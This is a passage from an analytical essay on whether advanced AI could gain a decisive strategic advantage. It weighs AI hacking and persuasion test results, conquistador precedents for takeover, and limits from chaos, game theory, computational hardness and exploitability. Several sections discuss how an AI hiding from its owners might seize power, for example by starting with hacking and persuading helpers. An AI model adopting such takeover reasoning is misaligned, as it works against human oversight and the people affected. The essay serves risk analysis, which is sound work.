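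AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two models had beaten a much harder range by December. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately left for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

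The test conditions favoured the attacker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the network was smaller than a typical company's, with no internet connection and no security team on duty. A set-up error also let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep off limits, although neither model obtained login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models.

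The lack of safeguards matters little to whether AI could give a state a decisive advantage, since a state that wanted to dominate others would remove them from its own models. The lack of a security team matters more, because a typical attack lasted 15 hours or longer, which would give alert defenders time to notice it and disconnect the machines.

Tests on real products give a more mixed result. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular asked models to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

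However, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since outpaced that trend. This supports the first premise in the case of hacking, although better training methods may explain as much of the improvement as greater scale.

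### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI. Compared with chats about something neutral, persuaders from the general public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

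The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve significantly.

The AI won mainly by writing more. A debater's average reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's had 294 words and arrived almost at once. A debater writing at the same pace would need nearly nine minutes to produce a reply that long. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. In Bostrom's terms, the AI had an advantage in speed, but the experiment detected no advantage in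 quality.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The participants were also volunteers talking to strangers, and shifting their views by a few points doesn't show that an AI could persuade an engineer to hand over a password. But an AI that could hold millions of conversations at once could look for the few people most willing to help it, and would not need to convince the average person.

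### The evidence for all six capacities

| Capacity | What it might win | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | More of every other capacity | METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress |
| Strategy | Plans that opponents do not foresee | Indirect: in AISI's test, models found their own way through a secured network, but nobody was fighting back |
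| Social manipulation | Helpers and political support | Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted opinions more than champion debaters did, though most of the effect faded within months |
| Hacking | Computers, money and secrets | Two models took over AISI's hardest network in all 23 completed runs |
| Technology research | Better weapons and tools | In the same test, Constantin reports, models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools; METR found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful |
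| Economic productivity | Money to buy hardware and labour | AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for capacities that researchers can test cheaply and repeatedly. A model can attack the same simulated network a dozen times, but nobody can rerun a war to see whether a strategy won through skill or luck. The economic evidence is also thin. In the fundraising experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. This shows skill at one kind of selling, which is only a small part of running a business.

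### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo looks to the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century for evidence about the later steps of the argument, since no AI has conquered anything. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés entered its capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 he fought his way out of the city with heavy losses, but he came back the next year and captured it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also began by seizing the emperor.

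Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that better weapons are not enough to explain these conquests. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and their opponents had never faced such invaders. He concludes that a small force with moderate advantages can sometimes conquer a huge region, even if it knows little about the place and its members quarrel with each other. An AI that advised the winning side in a human war might likewise end up as the real ruler.

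Considerable evidence supports the objection that Cortés and Pizarro owed much of their success to local allies and disease. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. One could fairly call the assault a revolt of the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects with Spanish help. Smallpox had swept through Mexico before the assault, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived.

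The allies fit Kokotajlo's argument, since he claims that the Spaniards won by getting other people to fight for them. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Disease is a more serious problem for his view. He answers that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had begun his conquest, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But holding ports is much easier than ruling an empire. Kokotajlo allows that if disease was important, the lesson would apply mainly to times of chaos. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that reading more history has not changed his overall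 opinion.

The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. By Kokotajlo's own account, they had better equipment and more experience. He suggests that intelligence might help an AI as experience helped the Spaniards, but that is the point in dispute. If he is right about the history, the conquests show that a small group can sometimes win enormous power from a moderate advantage, but not that intelligence would be that kind of advantage.

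### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this objection in a review of Bostrom's book. He accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but they are not superintelligent by comparison. No one understands what made Einstein cleverer than other people well enough to say how hard it would be to surpass him by the same margin. Davis was also unimpressed by speed, since "all that running faster does is to save you time".

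MIRI replies that Bostrom claimed less than this. An AI would not have to be all-powerful to defeat people, any more than people had to be all-powerful to gain the upper hand over chimpanzees. A millionfold difference in speed would be far larger than any difference between elephants and mice. MIRI thinks saving time is exactly the danger, since someone who travelled back a thousand years with all of today's knowledge and technology could perhaps become the most powerful person alive.

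MIRI is right that time can decide a conflict. But the time traveller brings the technology along, whereas an AI that thought of a new weapon would still have to build it. MIRI partly concedes this, saying that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, the time needed to build one might matter more than the AI's speed of thought.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that individual intelligence explains human power at all. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American is more powerful because of knowledge, tools and institutions that millions of other people built. So we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people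 several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century.

The cleverest people do not dominate others within a society either. Grace cites a rough estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence. Companies are another difficulty for the argument, because they have goals that differ from most people's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet they have not taken over the world.

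The comparison with von Neumann works well against a single AI but less well against Karnofsky's scenario, in which there are as many AIs as people in a large country. Grace accepts that a society-sized group of AIs could achieve what a society can, and guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and coordinating with one another. The evidence from salaries is weak because the gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap Bostrom has in mind. Grace answers that human ability varies a great deal in some fields, such as chess, but we can't infer from this what happens beyond the human range.

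It is harder to answer Grace's point that people get much of their power from what society lets them do, such as own property, sign contracts and hold office. AIs have none of these rights, and the money they earn goes to their owners. They would also be competing with people who had AI tools, so the gap in ability might be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests. Both points apply mainly to an AI acting for itself, not to a government or company that uses one.

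### Who sets the pace

People may hand these privileges to an AI, so it might not have to win them. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* describes two hypothetical investment firms whose equally good AIs choose their trades. One has a team check every recommendation, and the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. The essay predicts that the same pressure will put AI in charge of large parts of the economy and infrastructure. Removing it would then do great harm. If a hospital saved 200 patients a week with AI and 100 without it, switching the AI off would let 100 more people die each week.

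This may happen more slowly than the essay suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in AI itself does. They reject the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which set out an earlier version of their position, compares AI to electricity and the internet and opposes treating it as a separate species. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, explains one of their examples, which is that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody redesigns them.

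This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or government departments overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone could use AI to seize power. A drug company has to wait for regulators to approve its product, while a hacker needs no approval to break into a network. Defending against a cyberattack may be slower than launching one, because organisations have to install updates, replace old equipment and train staff. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI, and if they are right about how slowly organisations change, it will take a long time to build.

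## Limits that bind any mind

Organisations could learn to change faster, but other obstacles would hold back any mind, human or artificial. Chaos makes some events impossible to predict far ahead, and nobody can reliably outguess an opponent who acts at random. Running experiments and building factories take time, and some problems seem to need more computation than any machine could supply. People who doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage often rely on one of these limits.

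### Prediction in chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost right soon becomes useless. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified pinball machine. The ball moves without friction among three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, spaced at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart.

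Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*. The ball then hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point than predicted, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, because the ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived. By the time the ball has crossed the distance *L* to the next disk, the real and predicted paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. Here 2*L*/*R* is 5, so every bounce makes the error at least five times as large.

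An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, therefore grows in 12 bounces to

5^12 × 10^-10 metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre might miss it. Better instruments would not help much beyond this point, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more precise.

Extra precision also extends a forecast very little. A forecaster who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine, since each further bounce requires five times the precision.

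*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies this reasoning more widely. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control a particular person precisely for long. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

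An AI might not need to predict individuals, though, because averages stay predictable in many chaotic systems. The AI in the persuasion experiments could not have known how any one participant would respond, but it shifted average opinion more than the champion debaters did.

Skilled players also avoid much of the chaos in pinball. Professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that bring it back, so it rarely goes near the disks. Heninger describes this himself, and concludes that players improve by keeping the ball where its motion is predictable. Critics on LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *You can't predict a game of pinball*, thought the example refuted him, since professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

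More broadly, the critics argue that controlling something doesn't require predicting it far ahead. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast electronics can correct its motion before it escapes. A robot with a high-speed camera can beat people at rock-paper-scissors without predicting their choice in advance, because it sees the hand take shape and responds in time.

This is a good reply, but control requires equipment in the right place. A state with satellites, factories and soldiers could correct its plans as a war went on. An AI hiding from its owners on rented servers would have far fewer ways to correct a mistake, so it would depend more on predictions. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle for an AI acting alone than for a government using one.

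*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictability ruled out effective planning, people couldn't plan either. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown that they have.

### Games without a sure win

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player decides by tossing the coin. If the first player chooses heads with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

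*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × ½ = ½.

The *p* cancels out, so nothing the first player does changes the odds, and even a perfect player loses half the rounds. Game theorists call choosing at random in this way a mixed strategy.

Alex Weisiger, the political scientist who wrote the Perry World House essay, doubts that victories would be easy, for a similar reason. Armies learn to be unpredictable, so any opponent, however intelligent, will lose a significant share of the time. Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany misled the French and British about where its main attack would come, and they sent many troops into the Low Countries while the German army advanced through the Ardennes, a hilly forest to the south. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. An AI might have recognised the plan as Germany's best gamble,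 but it could not have removed the risk. Weisiger also expects early military AIs to have blind spots, but this argument would apply even to an AI without them.

Opponents also adapt. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and hung nets to catch them. When a weapon gives one side a large advantage, the other side focuses on countering it, so a new AI-designed weapon might lose much of its value soon after its first use. Weisiger concludes that the first country to build AGI would gain a real but limited advantage over another advanced military.

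However, matching pennies makes war look fairer than it is. A mixed strategy guarantees a player the best result the game allows, but that result may be terrible. Suppose an attacker can cross a mountain range by any of ten passes, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The defender's best strategy is to choose a pass at random, but the attacker still gets through nine times out of ten. A new weapon or tactic can work like an extra pass. An AI could not make victory certain, but it might greatly improve its odds by changing the game in this way.

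People are also not very good at being random. If a player shows heads 60 percent of the time, an opponent who notices can show heads every time and match in 60 percent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, this gives the opponent about a 97 percent chance of winning more than half. An AI would therefore gain most from contests made up of many small encounters, such as hacking attempts or financial trades, and least from a campaign like that of 1940, which depended on a single gamble.

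Weisiger agrees that hacking is where an AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but thinks that existing precautions would limit the damage. One is the air gap, which means keeping a critical computer disconnected from every network. Weisiger writes that an AI would have no reliable way across. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives some reason to doubt this, because it describes how the US National Security Agency has got malicious software across air gaps on USB drives. That method depends on somebody plugging in the drive, so an air gap probably still stops many attacks.

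An AI that could win battles might also be unable to rule. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests, and expects that suspicion of AI propaganda would harden nationalist resistance. Because a decisive strategic advantage requires domination, the difficulty of ruling is a stronger objection to it than the argument about gambles. The objection is weaker if the AI is willing to kill the people it cannot govern.

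### Experiments and factories

If weapons don't last long on a modern battlefield, an army's strength depends on how quickly factories can replace them. Weisiger thinks this would limit even an army that made full use of AGI.

The delay is clearer in medicine. A commenter on the pinball essay pointed out that scientists can design an mRNA vaccine, the type many people received against Covid-19, in two days. Testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more, so an AI that produced the design instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 1 percent.

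The same calculation works for any project. If thinking makes up a fraction *f* of the time, and an AI does the thinking *s* times as fast, the project as a whole goes

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose thinking takes up 60 percent of the time needed to develop a new weapon. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people would make the project about 2.5 times as fast. An AI that thinks a million times as fast would also make it about 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 percent would take as long as before. Amodei's modest estimate of AI speed and Bostrom's enormous one would therefore lead to almost the same date.

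*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses similar reasoning against Bostrom's scenario of an AI that repeatedly improves itself. If each improvement needs more data and hardware as well as better algorithms, and these become harder to obtain, the process should slow down. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, expects AI to provide some decisive advantages in particular tasks. It argues that bottlenecks elsewhere and adversaries' countermeasures will limit their number, and that even a decisive advantage in one task may not win a war.

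The protection this gives depends on how much of the delay better thinking could avoid. A good planner might learn more from each experiment, run many at once, or choose a weapon that existing factories can already make. An attacker could also skip the safety checks that take up much of the year needed to develop a vaccine. The vaccine commenter feared that a superintelligence could use similar methods to design a dangerous virus. Another commenter replied that nobody could do this without a great many laboratory experiments. They disagreed about how many experiments a much better thinker would need, which there is no good way to estimate yet.

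Hacking avoids most of these delays because the attacker can run experiments on a computer. An AI short of time would therefore have good reason to start with computers and people and leave new weapons for later.

### Problems that are hard to compute

3-SAT is a well-known hard problem in computer science. Given a set of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices. If a computer that tries them all becomes a million times faster, it can handle only about 20 more variables, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

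*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argued from examples like this that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some problems well. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, went further, arguing that hard problems surround humans and AIs alike, so an AI could never manipulate information as freely as many people fear. People could also use such problems to build barriers against AI. Cryptographers already do this when they protect a message with a calculation that an eavesdropper could not finish in any useful time.

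Most of this hardness is unproven. 3-SAT belongs to a class called NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some positive constant *c*.

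In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved this hypothesis false by finding a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of

*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*),

leaving out constant factors. As *n* grows, the part after the first multiplication sign shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any constant *c*. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal version of its Claude model had discovered.

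Neither result will soon help anyone solve real problems faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow notes that the algorithm also brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs already in use for problems like 3-SAT.

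But the refutation does weaken the evidence that other problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a list, written two years earlier, of reasons to believe several well-known problems are hard. One reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though the list included the caveat that this was not mathematical evidence. AI has now found a method that all those people missed. So human failure to solve a problem is much weaker evidence than it seemed that a superintelligence couldn't solve it.

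AI has also proved that some things are hard. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof about the permanent, a quantity calculated by multiplying and adding the entries in a square table of numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof shows that the number of operations needed to calculate the permanent using only addition and multiplication grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. A theorem of this kind applies to every mind, including the AI that proved it. But ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so the permanent might still be easier for them.

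Hard mathematical problems protect people most directly through cryptography. In April, Adams wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography useless. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Separately, Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four Anthropic papers about the kind of encryption those newer standards use. One describes a new quantum attack on it that would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support its security. Some of Adams's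 barriers have therefore weakened while others look stronger, and people know this only because the companies disclosed it.

Even a problem that is truly hard may give little protection. Gwern points out that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas most people would settle for a good answer in an ordinary case. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Spies who can't break a code can steal the key or tamper with a computer in the post. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours. Similarly, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P and NP are different, computers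 may do well enough on the problems people care about.

Hardness might still slow an AI's attempts to improve itself. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, supposes that designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work. An AI with twice the intelligence of its makers, doing twice as much work as they did, could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70 percent of its own. Gwern replies that the AI could use more computing power, or look for improvements to its own design instead of starting from scratch. Nobody knows whether the work grows as *N*².

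### When both sides face the same limit

A limit that applies to everyone can still leave one side ahead. In June 1944, nobody could predict the weather over the English Channel weeks in advance. But Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms that German forecasters missed, and the invasion of Normandy caught the defenders by surprise. An AI that could predict events only slightly further ahead than human generals might gain a similar advantage many times in one war.

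A limit may also be far above human ability. In the discussion of pinball, one commenter noted that Go programs cannot predict with certainty who will win a game between two professionals, yet they play much better than the professionals do. If there is a limit to how well anyone can play Go, it is high enough that programs could still beat the human champions.

Another commenter replied that a weaker Go player can start with extra stones, and that with enough of them an average player would beat even a perfect opponent. Humans would begin a conflict against an AI with a similar head start, since they own nearly all the factories, armies and computers. The limits on prediction, production and computation make that head start more valuable, because they make an AI's victory slower and less certain and mean it would require more resources. But nobody knows how large a head start humans would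 need, so it doesn't follow that they would win.

This handicap may also be shrinking. A third commenter objected that the people least worried about AI are giving it as many advantages as they can, for instance by letting it run companies and infrastructure. A state that used AI against its rivals would not face the handicap.

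## What it means for a highly capable agent to be exploitable

People who own most of the world's factories and armies could use them better if they knew of a mistake the AI reliably makes. How much this would help depends on how badly the AI does against an opponent who plans around the mistake. Game theorists measure this with a quantity called exploitability.

### Measuring exploitability

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much better than the game's guaranteed value an opponent can do by playing the best reply to it. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the formula is

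exploitability of *s* = (maximum over all *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*)) − *v*.

Here *u*(*t*, *s*) is what the opponent wins on average by playing strategy *t* against *s*, and *v* is what the opponent wins on average when both sides play perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Two perfect players break even on average, so *v* is 0. Suppose somebody plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

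| Opponent's reply | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best reply is to play paper every round, so the biased player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who has noticed the bias will be about 25 points ahead after 100 rounds.

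A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each throw a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. But Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this player only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, even though that opponent is easy to beat. To win more, the player would have to choose paper more often, and would then be open to scissors. So an AI that takes full advantage of human mistakes also gives people something to exploit, if they can work out what it is doing.

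By this measure, a superb chess player who always loses to one particular line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who resigns every game, because the best reply beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how hard the best reply is to find, for example by how much training a program needs to learn it. This second measure may matter more in a war, because a flaw that takes ten years to find is no help if the war lasts a month.

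Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a large game such as Go, which has around 10^170 positions. Researchers instead train a program to beat one fixed opponent, and its winnings show that the opponent is at least that exploitable. If the program fails, a better attack might still exist, so testing can't prove that an AI has no flaws.

An agent can have a good record against ordinary opponents and still be exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) examined leading poker programs, including those that came second and third in that year's main computer poker competition. Against an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy, all of them would have lost more money than a player who folds every hand.

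### How a weak player can beat a champion

In most sports, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, we expect A to beat C. Game theorists call this transitivity. A game is non-transitive when it contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses an example with three rock-paper-scissors players. One plays rock 90 percent of the time, one paper and one scissors, and each divides the remaining 10 percent equally between the other two throws. The paper player beats the rock player in

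0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × (0.05 × 0.05) = 81.5 percent

of rounds. The scissors player beats the paper player equally often, and the rock player beats the scissors player. Each of them therefore has the same overall record and should have the same Elo rating, which would wrongly predict that any two of them are evenly matched. Kokotajlo's Elo ratings for countries at war would miss cycles for the same reason.

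In such a cycle, a weak player can beat a champion with a style that happens to exploit the champion's weakness. It is unclear how often this happens at high levels of skill, but Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that it becomes rare. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that skill. The top is widest in the middle and narrows to a point at perfect play. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. But these strategies use their early moves to signal which of them should win, and no serious player would adopt one. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same spinning-top shape in records of real chess games.

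*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception to this picture, a cycle at a high level of play in which human amateurs beat a program that beats KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional. The spinning top may still describe most strategies correctly. But a superintelligence near the point of the top would have little to fear from weak players only if the picture held everywhere, because an attacker needs just one exception.

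### An AI whose mistakes nobody could predict

Many people assume that a superintelligence would have no such exceptions, because it would already have found any flaw humans could find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this idea precise in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He calls an agent efficient relative to you in some field if it never makes a real error there that you could systematically predict.

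Epistemic efficiency means that you can't tell in advance which way the agent's estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if you had a good reason to expect its estimate to be 10 percent too high, it could use the same reason to lower the estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to the share prices of large companies. They are often wrong, but someone who claims to reliably predict 10 percent changes a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

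An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary person at chess. If the program seems to blunder, the person should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Similarly, a general fighting an AI that was efficient relative to all of humanity should expect any gap in the AI's defences to be either harmless to it or a trap.

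Yudkowsky wrote that no such agent existed outside very limited domains, such as noughts and crosses. He would not rule out that a person had found a better move than a chess program, even one that played far better than any human.

A reader of the entry offered a short argument that every superintelligence would be efficient. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly keep a bias, since it would correct any bias it knew about.
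2. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors in its own predictions.

Suppose a person could predict one of the AI's errors. By the second premise the AI could predict it too, and by the first it would already have corrected it. So the AI can have no errors that a person could predict.

The second premise is weak. An AI could be much better than people at finding its own errors and still miss a particular one that a person notices. A chess champion is far better than a club player at spotting the champion's mistakes, but a club player in the audience may occasionally see one first. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such lapses. The first premise is also doubtful when quick action matters more than a considered estimate. For example, a goalkeeper may know that he dives too early and still do it.

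People might also find by experiment a mistake they would never have predicted by thinking about it. Someone with a copy of the AI could put it in millions of situations, see where it went wrong, and then predict the error. The AI could run the same search on itself, probably with more computers, but it might not test the same situations.

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect few flaws. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that the practical ways of building a very powerful agent involve strong pressure to improve it in general, and that the agent would also improve itself. He thought this pressure was 75 percent likely to apply. His exception was an AI that became powerful because its makers ran known methods on enormous amounts of computing power. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from larger training runs, so that exception deserves more weight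 than he gave it.

An AI could also be dangerous long before it was efficient, as another reader of Yudkowsky's entry pointed out. The reader noted that efficiency is a real threshold only for how hard it would be for humans to do anything useful, which is the question for anyone hoping to resist an AI. Companies can be powerful and still make predictable errors. Yudkowsky mentions that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that the executive was a mistake. The mistake lasted because they had no way to profit from correcting it.

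### The Achilles Heel hypothesis

In Greek myth, Achilles was a nearly invincible warrior who died when an arrow hit his heel. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that a superintelligence might have a similar weakness. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) His Achilles Heel hypothesis is that an agent can be extremely good at achieving its goals and still have a lasting flaw in the way it makes decisions, which an adversary could use to make it choose badly. Such a flaw has four properties:

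- **Implantability:** it is possible to introduce the flaw through design or training.
- **Stability:** the flaw remains in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in certain unusual situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does little or no harm in typical situations.

A subtle flaw could survive in such a capable agent because training corrects the mistakes that show up in it, and a subtle flaw hardly ever does. Casper says researchers could refute the hypothesis by showing that AIs of human ability or above could rarely or never have such flaws.

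He looked for candidates in the paradoxes of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, because puzzles that confuse people might also confuse an AI.

### A money pump with two boxes

A money pump is a series of deals that an agent willingly accepts but that together are certain to leave it poorer. One of Casper's examples exploits agents that follow causal decision theory, the rule that an agent should choose the action it expects to cause the best result. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* calls this the standard academic theory and notes that narrow AI systems that compare the effects of their options follow it implicitly.

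In the game, a predictor who has read the agent's program offers it two closed boxes, A and B. Before each round, the predictor works out which box the agent will take, then puts a $1 charge in that box and $3 in the other. The agent knows these rules and is free not to play.

Let *p* be the probability, in the agent's opinion, that the predictor expected it to take box A. The agent then values the boxes at

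A: −1 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3 − 4*p*

B: 3 × *p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

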